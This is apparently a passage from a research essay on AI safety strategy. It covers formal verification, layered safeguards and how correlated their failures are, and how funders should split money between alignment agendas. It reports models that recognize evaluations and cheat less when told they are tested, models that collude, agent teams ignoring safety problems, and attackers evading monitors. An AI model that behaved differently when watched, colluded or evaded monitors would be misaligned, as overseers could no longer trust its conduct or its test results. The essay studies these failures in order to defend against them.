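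But the company could also train a Scientist AI as a separate system and use it to check the ordinary model's actions, a use the Scientist AI proposal includes. The same research program would then be a rival bet when it competes to supply the main model and a layer of defense when it guards one. Approaches that can't be combined in a single network can sometimes be combined in a larger system, if someone funds both.

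### Guaranteed safe AI

Formal methods avoid much of this conflict because they can work from outside the AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for using them. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

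For the grid, the world model would describe how the network responds to changes in supply and demand. The specification might require that no line carry more than its safe load. The verifier would have to show that the AI's proposed settings keep every line within that limit for every pattern of demand the world model allows. The check would not depend on how the company trained the AI or whether anyone can interpret it.

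In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark explains why this appeals to people who worry about superintelligence. He argues that trying to prevent harm isn't enough against an adversary smarter than the people guarding it. He wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, which no AI can break, and that would be a much stronger kind of proof than persuading a judge that a system is safe.

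Critics object that a proof about the world model doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

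Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that helps to show how much this matters. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a system with a perfect proof will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If each step has a one in a thousand chance of error, the chance of no errors is 99 percent over ten steps but only 37 percent over a thousand, even if the proof itself is flawless.

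Nora Ammann, who helped write the proposal, defends it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann accepts that a world model is never a perfect copy, but says it can err on the side of caution. For example, one could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting the virus if any pair might let it in. This rule would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann admits that the full biosecurity system built on this idea is beyond current capabilities.

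Ammann also suggests giving guarantees for short periods and renewing them. By the formula above, renewal only helps if the operators check the world model against new measurements in the meantime. Otherwise the errors add up as before. So the plan includes a monitor that compares predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler, trusted system if they diverge. In one version, the verifier only has to show that the grid stays in a condition from which the simpler controller can recover, not that the advanced AI is safe at every moment.

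Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models with a more general argument. They say an AI could only carry out a complicated plan to seize control if it could predict the world very well, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model should be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI's knowledge might be spread through its network in a form that no one can audit. They themselves say that models of human behavior may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. They propose allowing for a range of human behavior without predicting which kind will occur, but for some tasks that range may be too wide for anyone to prove anything useful.

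The critics seem right about the general case, and Ammann concedes much of their point. Ammann's reply recommends the approach for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science behind them, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open. The grid company could therefore use formal methods for the control software and perhaps the settings, but it would need other protection for the advice to engineers.

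The purpose of the approach has also changed. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues argued that it was necessary and that the main alternatives were inadequate, which makes it sound like a rival bet. Ammann's reply presents it as part of a portfolio, to be used with current methods.

### What cheap proofs change

The cost of writing proofs was long a strong practical objection to formal methods, but it has fallen sharply. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of them came with a complete certificate for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. It puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

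Size is also less of an obstacle. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of checkable code, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models that month to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

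Hardly anyone understands these proofs yet. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years on one of the problems OpenAI's model solved and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. People can still rely on a proof they can't follow, from a model they don't trust, because the checker rejects any invalid step. This is encouraging for safety. Unlike scalable oversight and interpretability, checking a proof doesn't get harder when the model is better at fooling people, as long as the checker is sound.

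Formal proofs that are easy to produce also offer a way around obfuscated arguments. The classification of finite simple groups, a result in algebra, takes up tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it. When the startup Axiom Math translated it into checkable form, it found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. A debater could hide a false step from a human judge in an argument that long, but a proof checker would catch it. However, the claim must first be written in formal language, and most advice about running a grid is not written that way.

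So the hard part is now the specification. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mathematics, this check can take little work. One of the results, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, has a 199-page paper, but its formal statement uses a standard definition and is only nine lines long, which is short enough for an expert to read.

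There is no short formal specification for "never give harmful advice." Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require the AI never to give advice that it believes to be harmful. They would then need interpretability to read the AI's beliefs reliably, and a proof would be no more reliable than that reading. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases, and proof search can't settle those disagreements.

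Selection pressure is a problem here too. A model that learns to satisfy a specification may find the cases its writers forgot, just as a model can learn to satisfy a probe. Even a specification with no obvious gap may allow many answers, and a capable model could choose one with a hidden harmful effect. In reply, Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. The model could then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it very little room to do harm. But many practical tasks have more than one good answer, so engineers would have to loosen this rule or write much tighter specifications.

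The UK's ARIA-funded Safeguarded AI programme has already changed course because of AI progress. It began in 2024 with the hope of building consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. In November 2025, ARIA announced that the programme would no longer pay for a special team to develop AI for this work, because ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. By May 2026, Ammann was programme director and judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for modeling and verification, and its applications now focus first on cybersecurity. Formal methods have a more modest role here, but engineers can often specify what they want the software to do.

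Ammann expects that as proofs get easier to produce, trust will rest mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants people to audit these with AI help. An AI assistant might look for surprising consequences of a specification, or for cases its writers overlooked. This is scalable oversight applied to formal methods. If the assistant misses or hides a gap, the proof checker will accept a harmful program that the gap allows.

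## Do the methods fail independently of one another?

The joint miss rate of 0.027 for three layers holds only if they fail independently, and an overlooked gap in a specification is enough to make their failures dependent.

Suppose one layer misses a share $p_1$ of dangerous cases and another misses a share $p_2$. Let $r$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same cases. The joint miss rate is

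$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two layers each miss 10 percent of cases, together they miss 1 percent when the correlation between their misses (r) is 0, 3.7 percent when r is 0.3, and 10 percent when r is 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that positive correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer but doesn't remove it, as long as that layer stops something the first one misses.

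Correlation between two layers' failures raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when each layer misses less often. With r at 0.3, two layers that each miss 30 percent have a joint miss rate of 15.3 percent, less than double the 9 percent they would have if they failed independently. Two layers that each miss 1 percent have a joint rate of about 0.31 percent, about 31 times the independent rate of 0.01 percent. So if a developer improves both layers without reducing the correlation between them, correlation accounts for a growing share of the remaining risk.

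The value of r depends on the cases as well as the methods, so two layers can look independent on one set of cases and closely related on another. The formula also covers only two layers. With three or more, the values of r for each pair aren't enough to work out the joint miss rate.

### Common causes and hard cases

Failures can be correlated because they share a cause, such as a flood that stops every pump in a power plant. If Dung and Mai's ten techniques each had a 0.1 chance of failing and failed independently, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten billion. If instead there were a 1 percent chance of a condition that defeats all ten, and they otherwise failed independently, each technique could still have a 0.1 chance of failing overall. But the chance of all ten failing would be just over 1 percent, about a hundred million times as high. Adding an eleventh technique with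 the same weakness would hardly reduce that chance.

Engineers can put the pumps in different buildings, but it is harder to deal with cases that are difficult for everyone. Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically that hard cases alone are enough to make such versions fail together.

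Let $d$ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given case. For any one case, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability $d^2$. Averaged over all cases, the joint failure rate is

$$\text{mean}(d^2) = (\text{mean } d)^2 + \text{variance of } d$$

The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Suppose layers built in this way miss 5 percent of easy cases and 55 percent of hard ones, and that one case in ten is hard. Each layer misses 10 percent of all cases. Two layers both miss the same case 3.25 percent of the time, more than three times the 1 percent expected if they failed independently, even though neither team copied from the other.

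John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile defense problem, all from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But 1,255 of the inputs made at least two versions fail, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to make the same mistakes.

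Using different methods can help where using different teams doesn't. Suppose a tenth of the cases are hard for one layer and a different tenth are hard for the other, with the same miss rates as before. Each layer still misses 10 percent, but together they miss only 0.75 percent, less than the 1 percent they would miss if their failures were independent. This is the best mathematical argument for combining several alignment agendas instead of funding three teams to work on one. It holds only if different cases are hard for different agendas, and agendas that look different may still have trouble with the same cases.

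### Dung and Mai's table

Dung and Mai look for shared weaknesses by rating seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. In one, developers won't accept the safety tax, which is the money, time or performance given up to make a system safe. In others, AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly, models become deceptive early in training, or AI systems collude.

Emergent misalignment is a less familiar condition. Researchers found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in many unrelated areas. The last two conditions are that judging how well a task was done turns out to be no easier than doing it, and that models generalize dangerously from alignment training, for example by behaving well only in situations like those in training.

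In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Unpaid safety tax | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging as hard as doing | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
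| Weak-to-strong generalization | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has five failure modes, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback has the same five plus collusion. Using both methods would do little for safety if any of these failures occurred. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap mainly to the training pipeline the two methods share.

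Debate has five failure modes and one unclear rating. Representation engineering has two failure modes, and the two methods share only dangerous generalization. In their discussion, Dung and Mai describe representation engineering as prone to early deception but not to debate's other weaknesses. This is a slip, because both the table and their own analysis count dangerous generalization as a key failure mode of representation engineering. In theory, the two methods complement each other well, but not quite as well as that passage implies.

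A bigger discrepancy concerns iterated amplification. In the October 2025 preprint, Dung and Mai rated it safe from early deception and collusion in the table, but wrote in the text that it may be prone to both. The version published in July 2026 has the same discrepancy. This matters because they recommend amplification, along with Scientist AI, for having the fewest failure modes. By the ratings in the text, amplification has four failure modes instead of two, twice as many as representation engineering.

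The ratings are judgments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some ratings could easily be reversed. For example, Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to keep working however capable a model becomes, because it detects the circuits that drive a behavior. People who doubt that researchers can interpret a far more capable model would change that rating from "no" to "yes", which would double representation engineering's overlap with debate.

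Counting overlaps also treats every condition as equally likely. If dangerous generalization has a 20 percent chance of occurring and defeats both debate and representation engineering, those two methods fail together at least 20 percent of the time. Human and AI feedback share five conditions. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of occurring, the two feedback methods would fail together from these causes only about 10 percent of the time, even though they share five times as many failure modes.

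The safety tax also differs from the other six conditions. If collusion defeats debate, representation engineering can still work. But a developer who adds a method with a low safety tax to one with a high one bears both, so combining methods makes this condition more likely to cause trouble.

Formal methods aren't in the table, but by the same kind of judgment, a proof checker should do well against deception and dangerous generalization and poorly against gaps in the specification. Suppose nobody at the grid operator realizes that a certain money-saving setting wears out transformers. Engineers will leave the wear out of the specification, human judges may approve the setting, and researchers are unlikely to look for a pattern in the model's activations that tracks the wear. Debate might avoid this shared failure, but only if a debater knows about the wear and points it out, and the judge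 believes the debater.

### A case where combining methods helped

Some experimental evidence suggests that two methods can cover each other's weaknesses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. They compared this filtering with circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Dung and Mai group circuit-breaking with representation engineering.

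The methods failed in different ways. Filtering still worked after researchers retrained a model on up to 300 million tokens, or pieces of text, about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could resist. But a filtered model could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Circuit-breaking was much easier to undo by retraining, but it made the model worse at using information from the prompt. The combination resisted a wider range of attacks than either method alone.

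However, none of the defenses held when the researchers both retrained the model and put the information in the prompt. Each method covered the other's weakness only when the researchers exploited one weakness at a time.

Debate and representation engineering could also fail together. In Dung and Mai's table, debate covers early deception and representation engineering covers collusion. If a model becomes deceptive early and the debaters also collude, both methods may fail. These conditions could well occur together, since a deceptive model has more reason to collude. Dung and Mai's conclusion that the pair "prevents almost all failure modes" therefore holds only if the conditions mostly occur separately.

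O'Brien and colleagues also tried a third method, training models on deliberately false documents about the subject. They found no compelling evidence that adding this to filtering worked better than filtering alone. It often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the unwanted knowledge, possibly because it taught them to guess better. A method that seems a natural extension of another can therefore add nothing to it, and only testing the two together will show this.

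### What happens when developers stack safeguards

The most direct measurements come from safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five of these safeguards on 1,119 labelled agent actions. One was a layer of fixed rules that looks for patterns in the text of an action, and the other four were AI judges, language models that read the action and give a verdict. Of the 1,119 actions, 560 should have been blocked, and the miss rates refer to those 560.

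| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate | Effective number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Rule layer and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |

The correlation formula gives an r of about 0.43 for the two judges and close to zero for the rule layer and the judge. The rule layer has a higher miss rate than either judge, but adding it to a judge helps much more than adding a second judge.

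The effective number of layers turns a joint miss rate into a count of independent layers. If n independent layers each miss a share g of cases, they miss $g^n$ together. Yang takes the geometric mean of the layers' actual miss rates as g, takes the measured joint rate as P, and solves for n:

$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g}$$

For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of what an independent layer would.

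Adding more judges helps only slowly. The table counts a verdict that refers an action to a human reviewer as a catch. If these referrals count as misses, since a reviewer may not be available, all four judges together are worth only 1.65 layers. Either way, the rule layer adds more than a fourth judge does. Yang took every possible set of three judges, added either the rule layer or the remaining judge, and totaled the new catches. With referrals counted as misses, the rule layer added 86 catches and the fourth judge added 22. With referrals counted as catches, the totals were 31 and 21.

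A layer can also improve without improving the defense as a whole. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services to the rule layer, which cut that layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, with referrals counted as misses. On top of any three judges, however, the new rules caught nothing extra. Reporting only the rule layer's own score would have hidden this.

Yang found that using AI judges from different companies did not make them more independent, among the judges whose versions were reliably recorded. Two earlier studies that Yang cites point the same way. In one, models that shared more errors were worse at overseeing each other, and in the other, models from different companies agreed on a majority of the cases that both got wrong. Using a rival company's model as the judge in a debate may therefore remove some common causes of error, such as a flaw in one company's training, but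 it probably won't make the judge independent.

It isn't clear why the judges fail together. Hard cases explain between 32 and 62 percent of their excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The rest could come from a weakness the judges share or from difficulty the measure didn't capture, so it's hard to know what to fix.

Yang also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges are independent. The tests detected no correlation, but they had too few joint misses to rule out a moderate one. Every layer missed most of the dangerous actions in 558 cases collected by another team. On those cases, the pairs with a rule layer came out about halfway between independence and complete overlap, though they still did better than pairs of judges.

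The biggest limitation of Yang's data is the lack of an adaptive adversary, since nobody changed the actions in response to what the safeguards caught. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched, and might then try to get past the judge separately. Even without an attacker, the rule layer missed 52.9 percent of the cases in an area its rules weren't written for. An effective count near 2 therefore describes these collections of actions, and a developer can't take it as evidence of protection against a capable model looking for a way through.

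### Models that recognize tests

If a model can tell that developers have staged a dangerous situation to test it, it may behave well there and badly elsewhere. This could spoil the evidence for many layers at once. A behavioral audit would find nothing, a probe would be trained on examples that don't resemble real misbehavior, and human judges would practice only on easier cases.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report on the same tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In earlier work on sabotage, UK AISI warned that models may act differently when they recognize an evaluation, which would make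 its own results less reliable.

Asking a model is not a good way to find out whether it recognizes an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

Reading the model's internals works better. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 model that used interpretability tools. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the internal readings suggested that the model thought it was being tested and that this affected something it chose to do, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

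A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat, with and without a line stating that this was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. Its predecessor's rate barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered a single setting and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold more generally, an evaluator whose tests are as easy to recognize could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five.

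A model's ability to recognize tests doesn't threaten the three agendas equally. A valid proof about a program holds whether or not the model thought it was being tested when it wrote the program. Interpretability is vulnerable when researchers build a probe from staged examples, but it can also reveal that a model suspects a test, which helps developers judge how far to trust their other results. Scalable oversight seems the most vulnerable because it trains and tests a model on its behavior in front of a judge. This common cause of failure is a reason to pursue all three agendas, but a weaker reason to run many behavioral audits.

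### Checkers that rely on each other

Layers can also weaken one another. The political scientist Scott Sagan described this problem in 2004 when he asked whether more guards would make nuclear facilities safer. An extra guard might be an insider who helps thieves. Guards may also put in less effort because they expect others to do the job, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

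This kind of reliance can do harm even if it doesn't change r, because it raises each layer's miss rate. Suppose two layers each miss 10 percent of cases when working alone, and their misses are independent. A developer would expect a joint miss rate of 1 percent. If each layer's team relaxes because the other layer exists, and each layer now misses 35 percent, the joint rate is about 12 percent, which is worse than the 10 percent that one careful layer would miss on its own.

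AI agents can behave this way too. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of a manager and eight coders. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers set a safety goal of catching nearly every case and a cost goal that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

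With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' software detected about 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two somewhat less capable models and at most 5 for the two least capable. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so more capable models don't always make worse teams.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they saw a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Each team's agents all ran on the same model as the single agent they were compared with, so a blind spot in that model can't explain the gap. The gap probably comes from how the team divided the work. The experiments don't show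 whether a team of different models would do better.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, peer review among coders and review by the manager, and also told reviewers to focus on safety. On the sepsis task, the only change that worked reliably was combining a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to fix any part of it.

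These agents were building software together rather than guarding a dangerous model, so the effect may not be the same size in a layered defense. But the same cause seems likely to occur there. An interpretability team might make its probes less sensitive to avoid false alarms, because it expects human judges to catch what the probes miss. The judges might look less carefully when they see no alarm. A company that wants its layers to be redundant should make someone responsible for how often all the layers miss the same problem, and should measure each layer while the others are in place.

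### From runtime safeguards to whole agendas

Yang's results measure how often safeguards that already work to some extent miss the same case. They don't show whether interpretability and debate will both prove unsound for the next generation of models. Dung and Mai's table addresses that larger question, but it contains no measurements, and they deliberately leave out monitoring. So the measured evidence and the evidence about agendas barely overlap.

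A layer's own score is still a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers, which follows from the mathematics as much as from Yang's data. Methods that work in different ways will also probably share fewer misses than copies of one method. Yang's rule layer is a bit like a proof checker, since neither uses a language model to check outputs, and the AI judges are a bit like scalable oversight. I therefore expect a proof checker and an AI-assisted judge to fail together less often than two AI-assisted judges.

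The comparison is loose, though, because matching patterns in text is much cruder than checking a proof, and nothing in Yang's data corresponds to interpretability. The agendas may also have to work on the same model, one that looks for weaknesses they share. And they can fail separately only if they can run together, which incompatible training designs may prevent. Yang's numbers shouldn't go into an estimate for agendas, or into a safety case that treats two argument legs as independent.

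Researchers could get a better measurement by running a debate, a probe and a proof checker on the same set of dangerous programs and counting how often they miss the same ones. The set would need to include programs from models that are trying to get past all three. The researchers could then estimate r for the methods as they exist now, although a sudden change in AI capabilities might make the estimate worthless.

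For rival bets, correlation depends on whether the research programs come to nothing for the same reason. Six independent programs with a 10 percent chance each had a 47 percent chance of at least one success. Now suppose there is an even chance that alignment is too hard for any of them, and that otherwise each has an independent 20 percent chance. Each program still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is

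$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8^6) \approx 0.37$$

A fall from 47 to 37 percent is a real loss, but the portfolio may still be worth funding. Failing together matters much less for long shots, which usually fail anyway, than for layers of defense that have to stop nearly everything. In the earlier example of layers, hard cases more than tripled the joint miss rate.

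## How does each view change the budget?

Two funders could agree about how good every agenda is and still set very different budgets. A funder who sees the agendas as rival bets eventually stops paying for the losers, while one who sees them as layers of defense keeps paying for every method in use.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example by the economist Richard Nelson about an air force that wants a new fighter. Each design has a 0.4 chance of being good. Building and flying a prototype shows whether a design is good or poor, and it costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A good design then needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force finishes only one aircraft, and it picks a good design if the prototypes include any.

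With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

$$10 + 0.4 \times 50 + 0.6 \times 100 = 90$$

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.36, so the expected cost is

$$20 + 0.64 \times 50 + 0.36 \times 100 = 88$$

and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The second prototype more than pays for itself. It costs $10 million, but it saves $12 million on average by making a good design more likely.

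A third prototype saves just $7.2 million in later costs, so it is worth building only if the air force puts a value on saving time. Nelson assumed that each month of delay costs $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice. The last column of the table adds this cost of delay to the expected cost.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
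| Two in parallel | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four in parallel | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Five in parallel | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the plan in the last row, which is to try the designs one after another. The air force builds one prototype and, if the design is poor, shelves it and builds the next. If it gets to a third design, it finishes that one whatever the test shows. This plan is cheaper than any of the parallel plans because the air force often doesn't need the second or third prototype, but it is the slowest. If a month's delay cost less than about half a million dollars, it would be the best plan in the table.

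Scherer also objects to charging a fixed sum for each month of delay. If an aircraft is finished late, the air force loses the use of it, so the cost of delay depends on how valuable the aircraft is. It therefore makes sense to try more designs at once when the result is more valuable.

### When parallel bets pay

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, is very unsure which design is best, and can build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. The fighter example adds a fourth condition, that delay is expensive.

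If each design has a chance $p$ of being good, the second prototype saves $p(1-p) \times \$50$ million on average, which is more than its price only if $p$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Outside that range, the air force is sure enough about the designs that a second prototype isn't worth buying, because either the first is probably good or both are probably poor.

This seems to count against funding alignment programs that have a 10 percent chance of success. But the air force has a fallback that alignment researchers may lack, since even a poor design ends up as a working aircraft. If every alignment program comes to nothing, there may be no method at all, so a success is worth far more than a saving of $50 million. Take the six independent long shots from the earlier example, and suppose each costs $20 million. The sixth raises the chance of at least one success by

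$$0.1 \times 0.9^5 \approx 0.059$$

It is worth its price if a success is worth more than about $340 million, and a method of aligning superintelligence would easily be worth more than that.

Early tests have to be informative as well as cheap. Nelson assumes that a prototype always reveals whether a design is good. Suppose instead that the test gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time, for good and poor designs alike. The expected cost would then be $92.8 million with two prototypes and $90 million with one, because the air force would sometimes finish a poor design that had tested well. If delay costs $1 million a month, the second prototype is still worth building, but only by a small margin.

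*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* reports that managers of real projects can collect the economic data they need for this kind of decision, and suggests that ignoring such data is costly. Alignment funders are probably in a worse position. Researchers can test a method cheaply on a small model, but nobody knows how often a method that works there will also work on a far more capable one. The accuracy of these early tests is the most important number for alignment funders, but they may not learn it until it is too late to use.

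The case for parallel alignment research looks strongest when time is short. Suppose the air force needed its aircraft within 48 months, so that only a good design from the first batch of prototypes would be ready in time. The chance of that is 0.4 with one prototype, 0.78 with three in parallel, and still 0.4 with three in sequence. Geoffrey Irving expects superintelligence within two or three years. A funder who agrees faces a similar deadline and has little reason to try agendas one at a time.

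A funder with more time can do better by spreading the bets over two rounds. In Scherer's example, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success would bring in $25,000 a year. If all the experiments run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66 percent chance of success. With two rounds, the most profitable plan allows for up to 174, which gives an 83 percent chance, because an early success lets the experimenter cancel the second round. The expected time rises from 1 year to 1.42 years. A second round adds a good deal of profit, while a third and fourth add little.

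Scherer also considers overlap between bets, using a simulation that treats research projects as darts thrown at a board of 100 possible payoffs. A second dart in the same place earns nothing, and of 100 darts, about 36 land where another already has. Scherer warns that an organization that favors one broad technical approach will waste more projects this way. Resolution makes a similar criticism of AI companies.

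### What to buy when every method stays in use

As Scherer explains, Nelson's model treats successful projects as near-perfect substitutes, so there is no reason to continue once one of them works. If agendas are layers of defense, further successes also have value, which strengthens the case for running projects in parallel.

A funder of layers should therefore buy whatever lowers the joint miss rate most per dollar, which can be a method that misses more cases on its own. Suppose a developer's existing safeguard misses 10 percent of dangerous cases, and the funder can add one of two methods at the same price. Method X also misses 10 percent of cases, including 80 percent of those the existing safeguard misses. Method Y misses 40 percent, independently of the existing safeguard. The joint miss rate would be 8 percent with X and 4 percent with Y, so the funder should choose Y.

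| Method added | Miss rate alone | Joint miss rate | Extra catches per 1,000 dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 8% | 20 |
| Y | 40% | 4% | 60 |

A competition based on each method's own score would eliminate Y, which misses four times as many cases as X. Yet the system with Y lets through half as many dangerous cases as the system with X. Comparing individual scores works for a funder who plans to use only one method, but not for one who is adding to an existing safeguard.

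X would give more protection per dollar than Y only if Y cost more than three times as much. Each method's price should include the losses from false alarms, because a method that keeps blocking harmless work wastes the developer's time and drives away users, and people may switch it off.

X adds even less once Y is in place. If Y also fails independently on the cases that the other two both miss, adding X lowers the joint miss rate from 4 to 3.2 percent. That is a reduction of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2 when X is the second layer. As long as the methods don't affect each other's performance, adding other layers can never increase a layer's marginal contribution, and may shrink it, because they can only reduce the number of cases left for it to catch.

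All of this requires someone to measure the overlap. So far, researchers have measured correlations only for runtime safeguards, so a funder comparing whole agendas would have to rely on judgment. It might be sensible to pay for the measurement first. In this example, a funder who knew only the solo scores would have ended up with twice the joint miss rate for the same money.

Layers also cost more to keep. Suppose three agendas each need $20 million a year for three years of research. After that, keeping one method in working order costs $10 million a year, and getting all three to work together costs another $5 million a year. Over ten years, a funder who keeps only the winner spends

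$$3 \times 3 \times 20 + 7 \times 10 = 250$$

million dollars, while a funder who keeps all three spends

$$3 \times 3 \times 20 + 7 \times (30 + 5) = 425$$

The extra $175 million is worth spending only if the second and third layers catch enough of what the first misses. The budget also has to cover upkeep, because developers keep replacing the model that the layers guard. If a new model raises Y's miss rate from 40 to 90 percent because nobody adapted Y to it, the joint miss rate rises from 4 to 9 percent, close to the 10 percent it would be without Y.

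### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two things substitutes if more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Redundant layers of defense are substitutes. If two layers independently miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of dangerous cases, both miss a share $m_1m_2$, so lowering $m_1$ by 10 percentage points lowers the joint miss rate by $0.1 \times m_2$. That is 3 percentage points if the second layer misses 30 percent of cases, but only 1 point if it misses 10 percent. So the better the second layer is, the less it is worth spending to improve the first.

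Jointly necessary parts are complements. If a system needs two parts that work independently with probabilities $s_1$ and $s_2$, it works with probability $s_1s_2$. Raising $s_1$ by 10 percentage points adds $0.1 \times s_2$, which is 3 points if the second part works 30 percent of the time and 9 points if it works 90 percent of the time. The better the second part gets, the more it is worth paying to improve the first.

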